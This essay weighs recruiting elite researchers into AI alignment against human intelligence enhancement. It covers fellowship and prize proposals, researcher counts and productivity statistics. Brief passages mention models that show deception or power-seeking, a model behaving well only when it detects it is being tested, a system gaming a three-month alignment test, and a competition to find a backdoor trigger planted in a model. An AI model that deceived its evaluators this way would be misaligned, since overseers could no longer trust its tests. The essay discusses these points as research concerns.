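# Recruiting the ablest living researchers for AI alignment or creating more capable people

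## What are the two options, and why would anyone choose between them?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, including systems more capable than people. It is part of AI safety, which also covers misuse, security and policy. It differs from capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, whether or not that makes them safer. The field grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) around 2000, and until quite recently most academics dismissed it as fringe, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* recounts. Its central problem is still unsolved. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, notes that researchers have no comprehensive way to guarantee how an advanced system will behave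 in unfamiliar situations, and that tests can reveal failures but cannot prove that none remain.

Some people who do or fund alignment research think the problem is too hard for its current researchers. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at MIRI and came away believing that neither he nor anyone else is smart enough to solve it. People with this view have proposed two options, recruitment and enhancement. Recruitment means paying or persuading living people of proven or detectable ability to work on alignment. Enhancement, which some authors call human intelligence amplification, means using biology or technology to produce people of greater intellectual ability.

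Recruitment makes sense if people who could solve alignment already exist but are busy with something else. If there are too few of them, or none, it makes sense to create more capable people.

### What alignment researchers do

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, very large sets of numbers that a training process adjusts until the system's outputs score well. Because nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules, nobody can tell from the numbers what the system will do in a new situation. Most technical work on alignment tries to get around this problem.

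Theorists try to determine in advance which methods would still work on AI systems more capable than their overseers. One method they study is debate, which 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* lists under "scalable oversight", the effort to supervise AI systems that people can no longer check directly. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, who may not fully understand the question but can perhaps tell which side is being truthful. Theorists ask under what conditions the honest side would win, and what happens if a false argument is easier to make than to refute.

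Experimenters work on models that already exist. In an evaluation, they place a model in a test environment and record what it can do and tends to do. They also build "model organisms", small, contained AI systems that show early signs of deception or power-seeking, so they can test remedies before more powerful systems behave the same way. Other experimenters change the training itself and observe how the model's behaviour changes.

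Interpretability researchers look for patterns of activity inside a neural network that correspond to a concept or a step of reasoning, then alter those patterns to see whether the output changes as predicted. If this worked well enough, a developer could check why a model behaves well, which matters because a model may behave well only when it detects that it is being tested.

### How many people do it

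There is no official count of alignment researchers. The most recent estimate for the large companies appears in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a column Parmy Olson wrote for Bloomberg in March 2026. Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The firm found 373 people among more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but declined to supply their own figures. As a count of alignment researchers, it also errs on the high side, because Glass.ai included security work, temporary fellows and people who had taken part in bug bounties. It leaves out universities, charities and government institutes.

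The number is much smaller under a narrow definition. Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026), in *PSA*, could name only a handful of groups working directly on how to align superintelligent AI, meaning systems that surpass people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. They listed the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, a new organisation called Sequent, and some scattered academics and independents. Most of the safety community, they wrote, does indirect work such as evaluations, risk assessment and policy. A commenter on *PSA* objected that work on aligning present systems also counts, and put the number doing "direct alignment work" at a few hundred. This is a guess, though apparently an informed one, and it is of the same order as the Glass.ai figure. "A few hundred" is therefore a fair working number for alignment proper, and hiring fifty people could change the composition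 of a field that small.

Complaints about the quality of alignment researchers are older than these counts. In his 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about seven researchers, in a company of about 400, and that they were not the company's most celebrated. He did not blame OpenAI, because he thought it would gladly have hired more but few great researchers were working on the problem.

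### Why a few people might matter more than many

One reason to seek exceptional people is that alignment is pre-paradigmatic, meaning its researchers do not agree on the problems, the methods or what would count as success. Somebody has to find the right question before a manager can divide a large project among competent people, as managers do in a settled science. Adding more people who miss that question may not help.

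Ordinary science makes progress with ordinary talent partly because researchers can fail, look at what went wrong and try again. If a badly aligned superintelligence takes control, nobody gets a second attempt, so its designers must foresee errors they would normally discover by making them. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes alignment as probably solvable in principle but far beyond what today's researchers can solve "on the first critical try". It suggests that people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might manage this.

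Readers of *PSA* disagreed about how new sciences develop. One commenter claimed that nearly every new science since the 18th century had grown by trial and error, with deep theory usually arriving much later. Another cited general relativity as a counterexample. Einstein set out the equivalence principle in 1907 and published his field equations in 1915, and physicists have spent the century since then confirming the theory. The first commenter replied that relativity is famous because it is an exception. If alignment advances by trial and error, it needs more researchers and more computing power, and a very good experimenter is worth perhaps a few merely good ones. If it needs a theory like general relativity, a thousand competent people may be a poor substitute for one Einstein. A third commenter granted that theory without experiments has a bad record, but argued that experimenting on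 an actual superintelligence would mean building the thing that kills us.

Many researchers reject the premise. In March 2026 Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reported that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies were sufficient and saw no point in further speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment. If they are right, both options would spend a lot of money on a problem that ordinary work is already handling. Many researchers also favour a rival plan, which is to align the next generation of AI systems well enough that those systems can do the later research. This would make exceptional humans less necessary, provided that people can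 trust the systems' work.

### Recruitment and enhancement, with an example of each

Recruitment looks for people whose record or test results suggest unusual ability, and tries to move them into alignment work. Recruiters may offer a salary, a research post or an argument about the stakes, and the boldest proposals would offer millions of dollars. The mathematician Daniel Murfet made the kind of move recruiters hope for when he gave up a tenured position in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, an alignment organisation that tries to connect pure theory with experiments on large models. His example doesn't show how many others would follow, or what it would take to persuade them. *Sequent*, the June 2026 announcement of a new organisation also called Sequent, mentions Murfet's move and argues for bringing such people together. The founders think science goes fastest when very talented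 researchers share a building and talk regularly, and that only a small number of people are well placed to do this work.

Enhancement covers anything from brain implants to drugs, but its advocates mostly favour reprogenetics, which means choosing or changing the genome of a future child. The simplest method is embryo selection. A laboratory reads the DNA of several embryos that a couple has produced through in vitro fertilisation, and the couple picks one with the help of a polygenic score, a prediction made by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. More ambitious methods would edit embryos or select over several generations of cells. *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a guide to possible projects for a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant round, considers the approach quite likely to work but notes that it can benefit only future children.

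### Standard deviations and IQ

Advocates of enhancement state their goals in standard deviations (SDs). The standard deviation is a unit of spread. When a trait follows the bell-shaped normal curve, about 68% of people fall within one SD of the average and about 95% within two. Test makers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and one SD is 15 points, which makes 130 a score two SDs above average. Rarity grows much faster than the score does, as the normal curve implies:

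| SDs above average | IQ | Share of people at or above | Expected number among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 1 in 44 | 180 million |
| 3 | 145 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 4 | 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 6 | 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 7 | 205 | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |

In the 2024 essay *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen sets a target of many people seven standard deviations above the mean. He reasons that reaching AGI safely will probably require solving philosophical problems that the present population could not solve in the decades available. (AGI is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work, though authors differ on the exact threshold.) He aims no higher because larger changes to how humans come into being would add needless risk. On a normal curve,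 the chance that even one such person is alive today is about 1%, so no recruiter could meet this target.

The bottom rows of the table go beyond what IQ tests can measure. Test makers set the scale using a sample of perhaps a few thousand people, and too few of them score near the top for the tests to distinguish four SDs above the mean from six. An IQ of 205 is therefore an extrapolation, and nobody knows what someone with that IQ would be able to do.

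An IQ test is a set of short problems with known answers, such as completing a pattern, defining words, remembering digits, and matching symbols under time pressure. People who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on the others, and the score summarises what the kinds have in common. A researcher also has to pick a question that may take years, tell a promising idea from a dead end before the evidence is in, and keep going when nobody knows whether an answer exists. The qualities Benson-Tilsen wants more of include creativity, wisdom, taste and judgement, which he says depend on "mental and social software" as well as on brains.

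IQ is therefore a stand-in for research ability. Suppose the correlation between the two is *r*, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If the relation is a straight line, people who are *z* SDs above average in IQ will be, on average, *r* × *z* SDs above average in research ability. With an invented *r* of 0.5, a group seven SDs above average in IQ would be three and a half SDs above average in research ability, which is rare but well within the range of people now living. We also can't tell from a person's position in SDs how much they will achieve. Someone at four SDs might produce twice the valuable work of someone at three, or fifty times as much.

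### Where the options compete

A funder can back both, so the choice is where the next donation and the next hour of work should go. *New cause area*, a post from March 2026, asks the effective altruism community to put more resources into reprogenetics. That community also funds a good deal of alignment research, and money it gives to a genetics laboratory cannot also pay a mathematician's salary. Time is scarce too, because few people have both the contacts and the inclination to start organisations in this area, and each can run only a limited number.

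The two options overlap less in the people and money they need. If Anyone Builds It appeals for biotechnologists, investors and regulators, hardly any of whom would otherwise do technical research on AI alignment. Enhancement can also attract donors with no interest in AI, because the same methods could also lower the risk of inherited disease. Its advocates expect benefits even if alignment stays unsolved, because abler people might design better treaties, or speed up medicine and science enough that there would be less reason to rush towards superhuman AI.

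### What the choice turns on

The choice depends mostly on how much researchers differ in what they achieve, whether anyone can identify the best of them in advance, whether those researchers would agree to work on alignment, how well they would work after changing fields, and how much time is left to solve the problem.

For recruitment, the answers to the first four questions multiply, so one bad answer can make the effort unproductive even if the other three are good. As an invented example, suppose an exceptional researcher is worth 100 ordinary ones, one in five of the people a recruiter approaches is exceptional, one in ten of those accepts, and a newcomer keeps half of their former effectiveness. Each approach then yields an average of 100 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, the work of one ordinary researcher, not counting the less exceptional recruits. If an exceptional researcher is worth only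 ten ordinary ones, each approach yields a tenth as much, and the recruiter might do better to advertise for competent graduates.

Enhancement also depends on the ablest researchers contributing far more than others, since otherwise creating more exceptionally able people would achieve little. Instead of searching for talented people, it relies on predicting talent from genes, which may work better or worse. People born through reprogenetics would not have to leave an established career, but they would still have to choose alignment over their other options as adults, and nobody can commit them to it in advance.

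The options differ most in how long they take. A recruit can start within months, while a child conceived tomorrow would reach the age of a beginning researcher around 2050, and the stronger methods of reprogenetics are not ready to use. *FAQ*, which defends reprogenetics against the objection that it will come too late, acknowledges that the objection is common, since many people expect AGI within a decade or two. Two funders who agree on everything else in this section could still choose differently if one expects AGI in 2035 and the other in 2070.

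## What has been proposed for hiring the world's best minds, and what are the objections?

The most detailed recruitment plan grew out of comments on internet forums. *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (Colbourn, 2023) lists its forerunners, the earliest of which is a 2014 comment on LessWrong, a forum whose users have long discussed AI risk. For years the idea was partly a joke. In 2021 a LessWrong commenter recalled the joking and asked whether anyone had considered actually paying "Terry Tao" $10 million to work on alignment for a year. Terence Tao is a UCLA mathematician who won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. In these discussions his name usually stands for a class of people, perhaps the hundred ablest theorists alive.

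Someone replied that it might be simpler to ask Tao. Another commenter doubted that $10 million would sway him but thought that a paid sabbatical with no strings attached, open to all leading theorists, would tempt many of them, because money is scarce in theoretical fields. Commenters also disagreed about whether mathematicians are the right people. Some held that alignment needs people who can form a picture of an unfamiliar domain and predict what will happen in it, whereas mathematicians explore domains they already know. Others answered that the most famous mathematicians became famous by inventing new domains. On that reasoning, a later commenter preferred the German mathematician Peter Scholze to Tao, because Scholze had built his career on giving structure to areas that lacked it.

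### Colbourn's plan

Greg Colbourn began writing his plan in November 2021 and stopped editing it a year later. He wanted to offer people of this calibre about $5 million each to spend a year on alignment. He was flexible about the terms, and mentioned contracts as short as three months and payments as high as $1 billion. The fellowship would be by invitation only.

He first suggested inviting people such as Tao, Gennady Korotkevich (a champion programmer), and anyone with a Fields Medal. He saw drawbacks in choosing people by prizes, which partly reward luck and tend to come late in a career, when people may find it harder to think in new ways. More generally, he proposed asking a panel of leading alignment researchers whom they would put on a "dream team", limited to people otherwise unlikely to work on the problem. He also suggested looking at olympiad winners, the best-paid engineers,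 and the graduate students of prizewinners who accept very few students.

Invitees would start with a two-week retreat somewhere pleasant, with all expenses paid and family welcome. They would spend the first week on assigned reading and the second in seminars and at dinners with people from the field. The organisers would then offer a longer fellowship to those who had shown real interest. Colbourn pictured this as a sabbatical, during which a professor would work mostly from home before returning to their old post. He was also willing to pay the employer, and imagined giving $5 million to UCLA alongside $10 million for Tao. He thought a week with the core readings of an introductory course might be enough preparation in a field as young as alignment, and he wanted newcomers partly because they hadn't absorbed the existing approaches.

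Colbourn worried that academics would dismiss such an offer as a crackpot's, particularly if it came from a lone cryptocurrency millionaire. He therefore wanted a prestigious host, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley or the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Fellows would have no duty to publish, because academics who need publications tend to produce many small results, and because some results might help developers build dangerous systems sooner. Fellows would instead discuss their work with the granting committee in strict confidence. Colbourn noticed that this arrangement might not suit a university, even though his plan relied on a university's name.

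At $5 million a year, a fellow working 2,000 hours would earn $2,500 an hour, and twenty fellows would cost $100 million a year. Colbourn conceded that promising students might be better value. But many programmes were already looking for students, and he knew of none that tried to recruit the world's best minds.

He worried most that fellows would drift into capabilities research, either because they came to want the money or because they sincerely decided that the danger was small. He thought this alone could make the plan fail. As a precaution, he suggested first asking each fellow for a rough research plan and continuing only with those who were aiming at a central part of the problem. He also expected some clever but irrelevant work and was willing to tolerate a good deal of it.

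### What became of the plan

Colbourn was about to publish in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its charitable fund had been one of the most likely sources of money for a project this size, and he felt it was the wrong moment to talk about spending millions on fellowships. When he published in March 2023, he added that he had already approached people and organisations privately and found nobody willing to take on the project.

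When a reader later asked about three of the main funders of AI safety, Colbourn answered that people at those organisations knew of the idea, but none was keen enough to try even the two-week retreat. He guessed that they were afraid of what might go wrong. By then, because of ChatGPT and GPT-4, he believed that too little time was left for the fellowship to be the best option and that a global moratorium on AGI development was more urgent. He had also come to suspect that nobody can make a superintelligence safe. In the same exchange, he called the fellowship the best idea of 2022 and PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, the best of 2024.

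The plan therefore failed for lack of a sponsor. Nobody made the offer, so its failure doesn't show how a Fields medallist would have answered.

Some of Colbourn's readers thought he should look for talent elsewhere. One described AI safety as more a social scene centred on the San Francisco Bay Area than a research community, and said that many people who could do good technical work would not fit in. This reader wanted the field to become blander and more professional, and to write up its ideas to academic standards. Another reader, with an Oxford master's degree in computer science and machine learning, offered to work on alignment for a year for $250,000, a twentieth of what Colbourn had proposed paying. The reader pointed out that people with this kind of background would actually say yes. Colbourn asked to see some of the reader's work.

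### Would they do the work?

Yudkowsky raised his first objection in the 2021 exchange. He wrote that MIRI would gladly pay Tao if Tao turned up wanting to work on alignment. But whenever Yudkowsky had asked about making such an offer, his advisers told him that nobody can pay people at Tao's level to work on problems that don't interest them. He added that MIRI had tried this extensively with university professors and it had not worked particularly well.

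The objection holds even if the great mathematician accepts. Someone who joins mainly for the money may spend the year thinking about prime numbers instead of alignment, and nobody can supervise their thoughts. Under Colbourn's plan, such a fellow would not have to publish anything, so the committee might not notice for some time.

Still, Yudkowsky gave little evidence. He did not name his advisers or say how much MIRI had offered the professors, and one commenter couldn't tell whether Tao had declined an offer or MIRI had merely assumed he would. Others pointed out that John von Neumann, perhaps the nearest historical equivalent to Tao, sometimes did contract work for very large fees.

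Colbourn had two answers. People who want nothing more for themselves may still want to support their field, and $5 million would pay for scholarships or help found an institute. He also thought that a large and prestigious offer would make people look seriously at alignment, and that some of them would then find it interesting. His example was the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined OpenAI after a serious offer, though he had said that only an absorbing technical problem could draw him in. The retreat suits this second answer because two weeks is long enough for a mathematician to find out whether the problem is interesting. It also costs a small fraction of a year's fellowship.

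### Would the work be any good, and who could tell?

Yudkowsky's second objection would apply even to enthusiastic recruits. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he wrote that you can't pay $5 million each to "a bunch of legible geniuses from other fields" and expect great alignment work. By a legible genius he means someone whose ability outsiders can easily confirm, usually because success in the field is quick and easy to judge. A programmer in a contest learns within minutes whether the program works, and mathematicians can check one another's proofs.

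He gave three reasons for doubting such people. They may do worse when they can't quickly find out whether they are right. They chose a field where their talent would be easy to see, which may not be where the world most needed it. And they probably lack whatever makes a good alignment researcher, because hardly anyone has it.

The last objection is weaker than it looks. Suppose one person in a million has the necessary quality, and that Fields medallists are a thousand times likelier than average to have it. Only one medallist in a thousand would then have it, as Yudkowsky says, but it would still be far better to search among medallists than among the general public. Yudkowsky himself grants that very talented people have better odds than a random stranger, especially if they are in their twenties, are genuinely interested and have done the reading.

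Yudkowsky's point about funders is harder to answer. He wrote that newcomers can't tell good alignment work from bad, and neither can the people paying them, unless he personally oversees them and judges everything, which he lacks the stamina to do. Elsewhere in the list he predicts that a billion dollars put into AI safety would mostly produce noise, which would drown out the little progress being made. Colbourn claimed only that his panel of experts would help choose the fellows. The panel would still have to judge what the fellows produced, and in Yudkowsky's view its members can't do this reliably either. The promise of confidentiality would make this harder, because outside critics would never see the work.

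Colbourn replied that Yudkowsky might be right, but that somebody should find out by trying, and he offered to contribute a significant share of his wealth. This is a good reply to the first objection, because a funder could invite fifty people to a retreat and count how many came and how many wanted to stay. An experiment would do less to settle the second objection. If experts disagree about what counts as progress, they would also disagree about the value of the work produced in a year of fellowships. The experiment would be informative only if the results were so good, or so poor, that even people with opposed views of alignment agreed about them.

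### The draft emails of 2022

In June 2022 a LessWrong user called P. decided to stop discussing the idea and write to Tao. P. posted a draft and gave readers until 23 June to object. In it, P. wrote that the heads of two AI organisations had said they wanted Tao to work on alignment. P. conceded that the problem might not be the most interesting one to Tao, but called it "very very important and urgent" and said it would affect his family.

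The two leaders were Yudkowsky and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who had described his own plan on the company's podcast. Hassabis said that as AGI approached, developers should stop making their systems more powerful and analyse them in great detail, perhaps even proving things about them mathematically. By then, he said, all the world's greatest minds should be working on the problem. He compared this team to the Avengers, film superheroes who assemble in an emergency, and said he had already told Tao that this work was more pressing than the best problems in mathematics.

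Most of the replies to P. were discouraging. Several readers disliked the tone. One of them said that Tao had no reason to trust a stranger's judgement of what was urgent, and that the message read like an attempt to pass on orders from people P. considered important. Another, who had a background in mathematics, had noticed that cranks regularly post on Tao's blog to tell him he is wasting his time, and expected Tao to ignore P. as he ignored them. Others thought an assistant would delete the email unread.

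A more general worry was that each clumsy approach might make Tao, and any colleagues who heard about it, less willing to listen to a better one. Readers therefore proposed reaching him through people he knew, or through computer science professors who already took the risk seriously. One advised P. to bring Tao a mathematical problem in an area he works on, such as random matrices. Another saw more promise in young researchers who had done impressive technical work but were less famous and less busy.

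To the objection that Tao would probably say no, P. reasonably replied that they could write to a hundred people like him. If each had a 2% chance of accepting, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least one would be about 87%. But a bad first email that halved everyone's chance of accepting would lower that figure to about 63%, which supports the readers' caution.

P. then learned that someone with much better chances would soon contact Tao, and gave up on that email. Readers later asked what had happened, but nobody reported a result. P. turned to a second draft, asking Hassabis why he was waiting. P. argued that if DeepMind paused near the end, its competitors would carry on, so researchers needed to start on the theory now. Colbourn had a similar concern. He doubted that there would be any clear signal of when to assemble the team.

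### Paying for results instead of time

Yudkowsky saw slightly more hope in promising a lot of money to anyone who turned out to have done good alignment work. With a prize, the funder doesn't have to guess who will succeed or pay a bored genius for a wasted year. But researchers then carry the risk. A tenured professor can risk spending two years on a problem and winning nothing, but a young researcher on a short contract may not be able to.

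A proposal from the autumn of 2022 was to award tens of millions of dollars or more for solving difficult open questions in alignment. Its author compared this with the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize, and guessed that people had spent about seven million hours on them in some twenty years. An alignment contest that did reasonably well might attract a fortieth of that, or 175,000 hours. A prize of $100 million would then buy research at about $570 an hour, less than a quarter of Colbourn's rate. The author regarded all this as very rough, and later thought the comparison too generous because a new contest would lack the standing that the Millennium problems have among mathematicians. The two rates also aren't directly comparable, because Colbourn would be paying for the time of selected people, while a contest would rely on whoever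 entered.

The main obstacle to offering a prize was defining the question. Everybody agrees on what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to establish, but a reader of *Why not offer a multi million billion dollar prize* observed that every proposed solution to alignment ends in a debate about its merits. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, encouraged people to look for a result that would deserve $1 billion. According to *What's an AI alignment result or product that would make sense*, he thought funders would be excited to back a well-designed prize, but he expected the design and judging to take a lot of work.

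*Proposal for an AI safety prize*, a response to Yudkowsky's list, suggests awarding the prize to whoever produces an AGI that appears to be aligned for at least three months. The proposal acknowledges that this would be an indication of alignment, not proof. A system that recognised the test could pass it without being aligned.

In *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, a LessWrong user proposes paying the thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million each to work on alignment for three months, with another $100 million for a solution that alignment researchers can't refute. The user expected the recruits to make no progress, but to become much more willing to agree that alignment is a real and unsolved problem. The plan would cost about a billion dollars. Commenters predicted that a thousand people would announce they had solved alignment without having understood what was supposed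 to be difficult about it. One recalled that Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, both leading figures in the field, had never agreed on whether one of Christiano's proposals was promising. If two such experts can't settle a question like that, a losing contestant has little reason to accept a panel's verdict.

*AI safety prizes*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for "solving alignment", to be paid only if a diverse panel agreed with a high degree of certainty that it had been solved. The post doesn't favour this prize, because progress will probably come in many small steps and a single prize at the end would reward only the last. It considers prizes more promising where the goal is easy to specify, such as a device that restricts a data centre to running AI models and prevents it from training new ones. It also describes a $50,000 competition,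 run by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which entrants had to discover a hidden trigger that the organisers had planted in a model. Prizes may have to be limited to small pieces of alignment work like this one, which have a definite answer.

### A Fields medallist changes field

Funders still mostly pay for time, in ordinary amounts. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports grants of up to $165,000 a year to each of four Canadian projects under the Alignment Project, an international funding coalition led by the UK's AI Security Institute. Colbourn's proposal would have paid one person thirty times that amount.

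Tao has taken up AI, but for mathematics rather than alignment. He belongs to a team of six at UCLA that is building a system to act as a research partner for mathematicians, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Scientists, Mathematician Terence Tao Awarded Laude Moonshots Grant* (2026). The whole team received a seed grant of $250,000, so it seems that AI can interest him without an offer of $10 million.

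On 23 July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a 38-year-old professor at the University of Toronto, received the Fields Medal, and he then announced that he was going to OpenAI to work on AI safety. His move is the closest thing yet to what Colbourn had in mind, though it happened without Colbourn's fellowship. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* quotes the machine learning professor Luca Ambrogioni, who joked, "It's like hiring Lionel Messi as project manager," which is a short version of Yudkowsky's second objection.

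Tsimerman's reasons fit the first objection fairly well. According to Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026), he had waited for years to see whether AI would become as important as some researchers claimed, then watched it solve problems he might have worked on himself. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper on how AI could destroy humanity. Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026) reports that he had also stopped supervising graduate students whose work had nothing to do with AI. It attributes his move to the importance of the problem and remarks that people who care most about money don't become mathematicians. But AI companies pay very well, so an outsider can't rule out that the salary helped persuade him.

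What he did next makes that less likely. By September he had dropped the OpenAI plan and founded a non-profit, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, with Andrew Critch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that it is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields to develop a theoretical basis for AI safety. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided the first $10 million, and the founders are looking for more. The $10 million would have paid two of Colbourn's fellows for a year. Split among thirty theorists, it comes to about $330,000 each before rent and computers, so the institute can't be relying on huge salaries. Its head is a respected mathematician, which gives it the kind of prestige that Colbourn thought his fellowship would need.

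It is still unclear whether great mathematicians can do great alignment work. The institute's first research semester begins in January 2027. Tsimerman told an interviewer that current safety practice amounts to asking a model to behave, checking whether it does, and stopping there if it behaves for long enough. He would prefer strict, controlled procedures that prevent a model from carrying out certain operations until other conditions hold, though he admitted that this is much easier to say than to do.

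## How unequal are researchers in what they achieve?

Colbourn would have paid a fellow $5 million for a year, and one of his readers offered to do the work for $250,000. If money is the only constraint, the famous fellow must achieve more than twenty times as much as the reader to be the better buy. People who study science have tried for a century to measure differences in what researchers achieve, mostly by counting papers and citations.

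### Lotka's count and Shockley's hurdles

In 1926 Alfred Lotka, a statistician at an insurance company, tallied how many papers each author had in an index of chemistry journals and in a historical survey of physics. He found that the number of authors falls roughly with the square of the number of papers. For every 100 authors with one paper there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. Under this pattern, known as Lotka's law, about six authors in ten have only one paper.

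Under Lotka's law, the share of papers written by the most prolific authors depends on the maximum number one author can write. The top 1% of authors write about 19% of all papers if that maximum is 100, and about 38% if it is 1,000.

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later became notorious for promoting eugenics, offered an explanation in 1957. The publication records he had gathered from Bell Laboratories and other research organisations were just as lopsided. In a typical set, reproduced in Zener's *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (1968), more than a third of the staff had published nothing in four years, while a very small fraction had written a large part of the papers.

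Shockley suggested that a researcher must clear several hurdles to publish a paper, and that the chance of publishing is the product of the chances of clearing each one. A post on an ecology blog, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, lists his eight hurdles: thinking of a good problem, being able to work on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, writing adequately, profiting from criticism, submitting the paper to a journal, and persisting with the changes the journal wants. Someone only 50% better than average at each would publish about 26 times (1.5⁸) as much as the average researcher.

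The example is extreme if taken literally. Each factor is a probability and can't exceed one, so a person can be 50% better than average at every hurdle only if the average researcher clears each one at most two-thirds of the time. At that limit, the average researcher publishes 4% of projects and the better one publishes all of them. Such people would also be rare. A commenter on the post calculated that if the eight abilities were independent, only about four researchers in 1,000 would be above average on all of them. In practice, abilities tend to be correlated, so people who are good at everything are more common than this, as are people who are bad at everything.

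Because the factors multiply, a researcher who is very bad at one of the eight steps publishes almost nothing, however good they are at the other seven. This makes Yudkowsky's doubt about geniuses from other fields more precise. A mathematician who moves to alignment might be excellent at seven steps and still fail at the first, finding a good problem, because nobody in the new field can supply one ready-made. Another commenter pointed out that a colleague with the missing skill could help, so a recruiter might do better to assemble complementary teams than to hire eight people with the same strength.

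### When is a star worth the price?

Shockley also concluded that a laboratory should hire the best researchers and pay whatever that takes. The best researcher in a laboratory might earn 50–100% more than the average while producing at least ten times as much. At double the salary and ten times the output, the laboratory gets five times as much per dollar as it does from an average researcher.

How far this reasoning stretches depends on how widely output varies. Shockley's data fitted a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a normal curve. Multiplying many independent factors tends to produce this shape. If the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of output is σ, the top 1% produce a share Φ(σ − 2.33) of the total, where Φ(*x*) is the fraction of a normal curve lying below *x*. The same formula, with a different cut-off, gives the output of rarer groups:

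| SD of log output (σ) | Share of total from top 1% | Average output of top 1 in 1,000 | Average output of top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 5 times the mean | 6 times the mean |
| 1 | 9% | 18 times | 33 times |
| 1.5 | 20% | 56 times | 132 times |
| 2 | 37% | 138 times | 428 times |

Suppose an average researcher costs $250,000 and a star costs $5 million. With σ at 1.5, a typical member of the top 1% is just about worth the higher price. With σ at 1, the funder needs someone from roughly the top 1 in 1,000 to break even. With σ at 0.5, even the top 1 in 10,000 deliver only a third of what they cost. If stars ask for only twice the average salary, as in Shockley's laboratories, hiring them pays in every row. A funder more limited by time than by money might accept a worse bargain, since twenty average researchers also need twenty desks, several managers and a year to hire.

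Research can take several talents without σ being large. A commenter on *How much does performance differ between people*, a 2021 forum post, multiplied two factors that each varied like IQ scores and found that the top 1% accounted for only 1.6% of the total. With eight such factors, the top 1% would account for about 3% if the factors were independent, and about 9% if they always rose and fell together. IQ has no true zero, so the percentages themselves mean little. The commenter worked in finance, where people blame the lognormal for underestimating extreme events.

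*How much does performance differ between people?* introduces a long, informal literature review by Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd, who wanted to know how selective effective altruist organisations should be when they hire. They found that inequality in output already produced varies widely between fields. Among applicants for jobs such as cook, the top 1% would produce 3.7% of the total. Among scientists with long careers, the top 1% write 4.0% of the papers and receive 7.2% of the citations. Among companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 1% hold more than 80% of the value.

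The figure for scientists' papers is almost the same as for cooks, although statisticians would call only one of the two distributions heavy-tailed. In the table, 7.2% of citations corresponds to a σ of about 0.87, a little below the row where a $5 million researcher has to come from the top 1 in 1,000. Todd's short summary for 80,000 Hours, *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), calls such differences important and often underrated, but also "often oversold".

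Both figures for scientists come from a fitted curve, and Daniel and Todd warn against extrapolating such curves beyond the data. A lognormal and a power law, the family that includes Lotka's law, can look alike over the observed range and diverge beyond it. Anyone who wants to recruit the hundred ablest living theorists, or to create people abler than them, is interested in the range where the curves can diverge.

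### Separating talent from luck

A scientist with a famous paper may be very good or may have had one lucky project. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tried to distinguish the two in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (*Science*, 2016). They studied 2,887 physicists whose careers had lasted at least twenty years without long gaps, chosen from the 236,884 who had published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010. They measured a paper's impact by how many citations it had ten years after publication. They then checked the main results in six other disciplines, including biology and economics.

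Their main finding was that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Physicists tend to have their greatest success early or in mid-career, but only because they publish most of their papers then. When the researchers shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers, the timing of the greatest success looked the same. Colbourn had worried that prizewinners might be past their best, but this evidence suggests that if an older physicist is still writing papers, the next one is as likely to be their most cited as any they wrote when younger.

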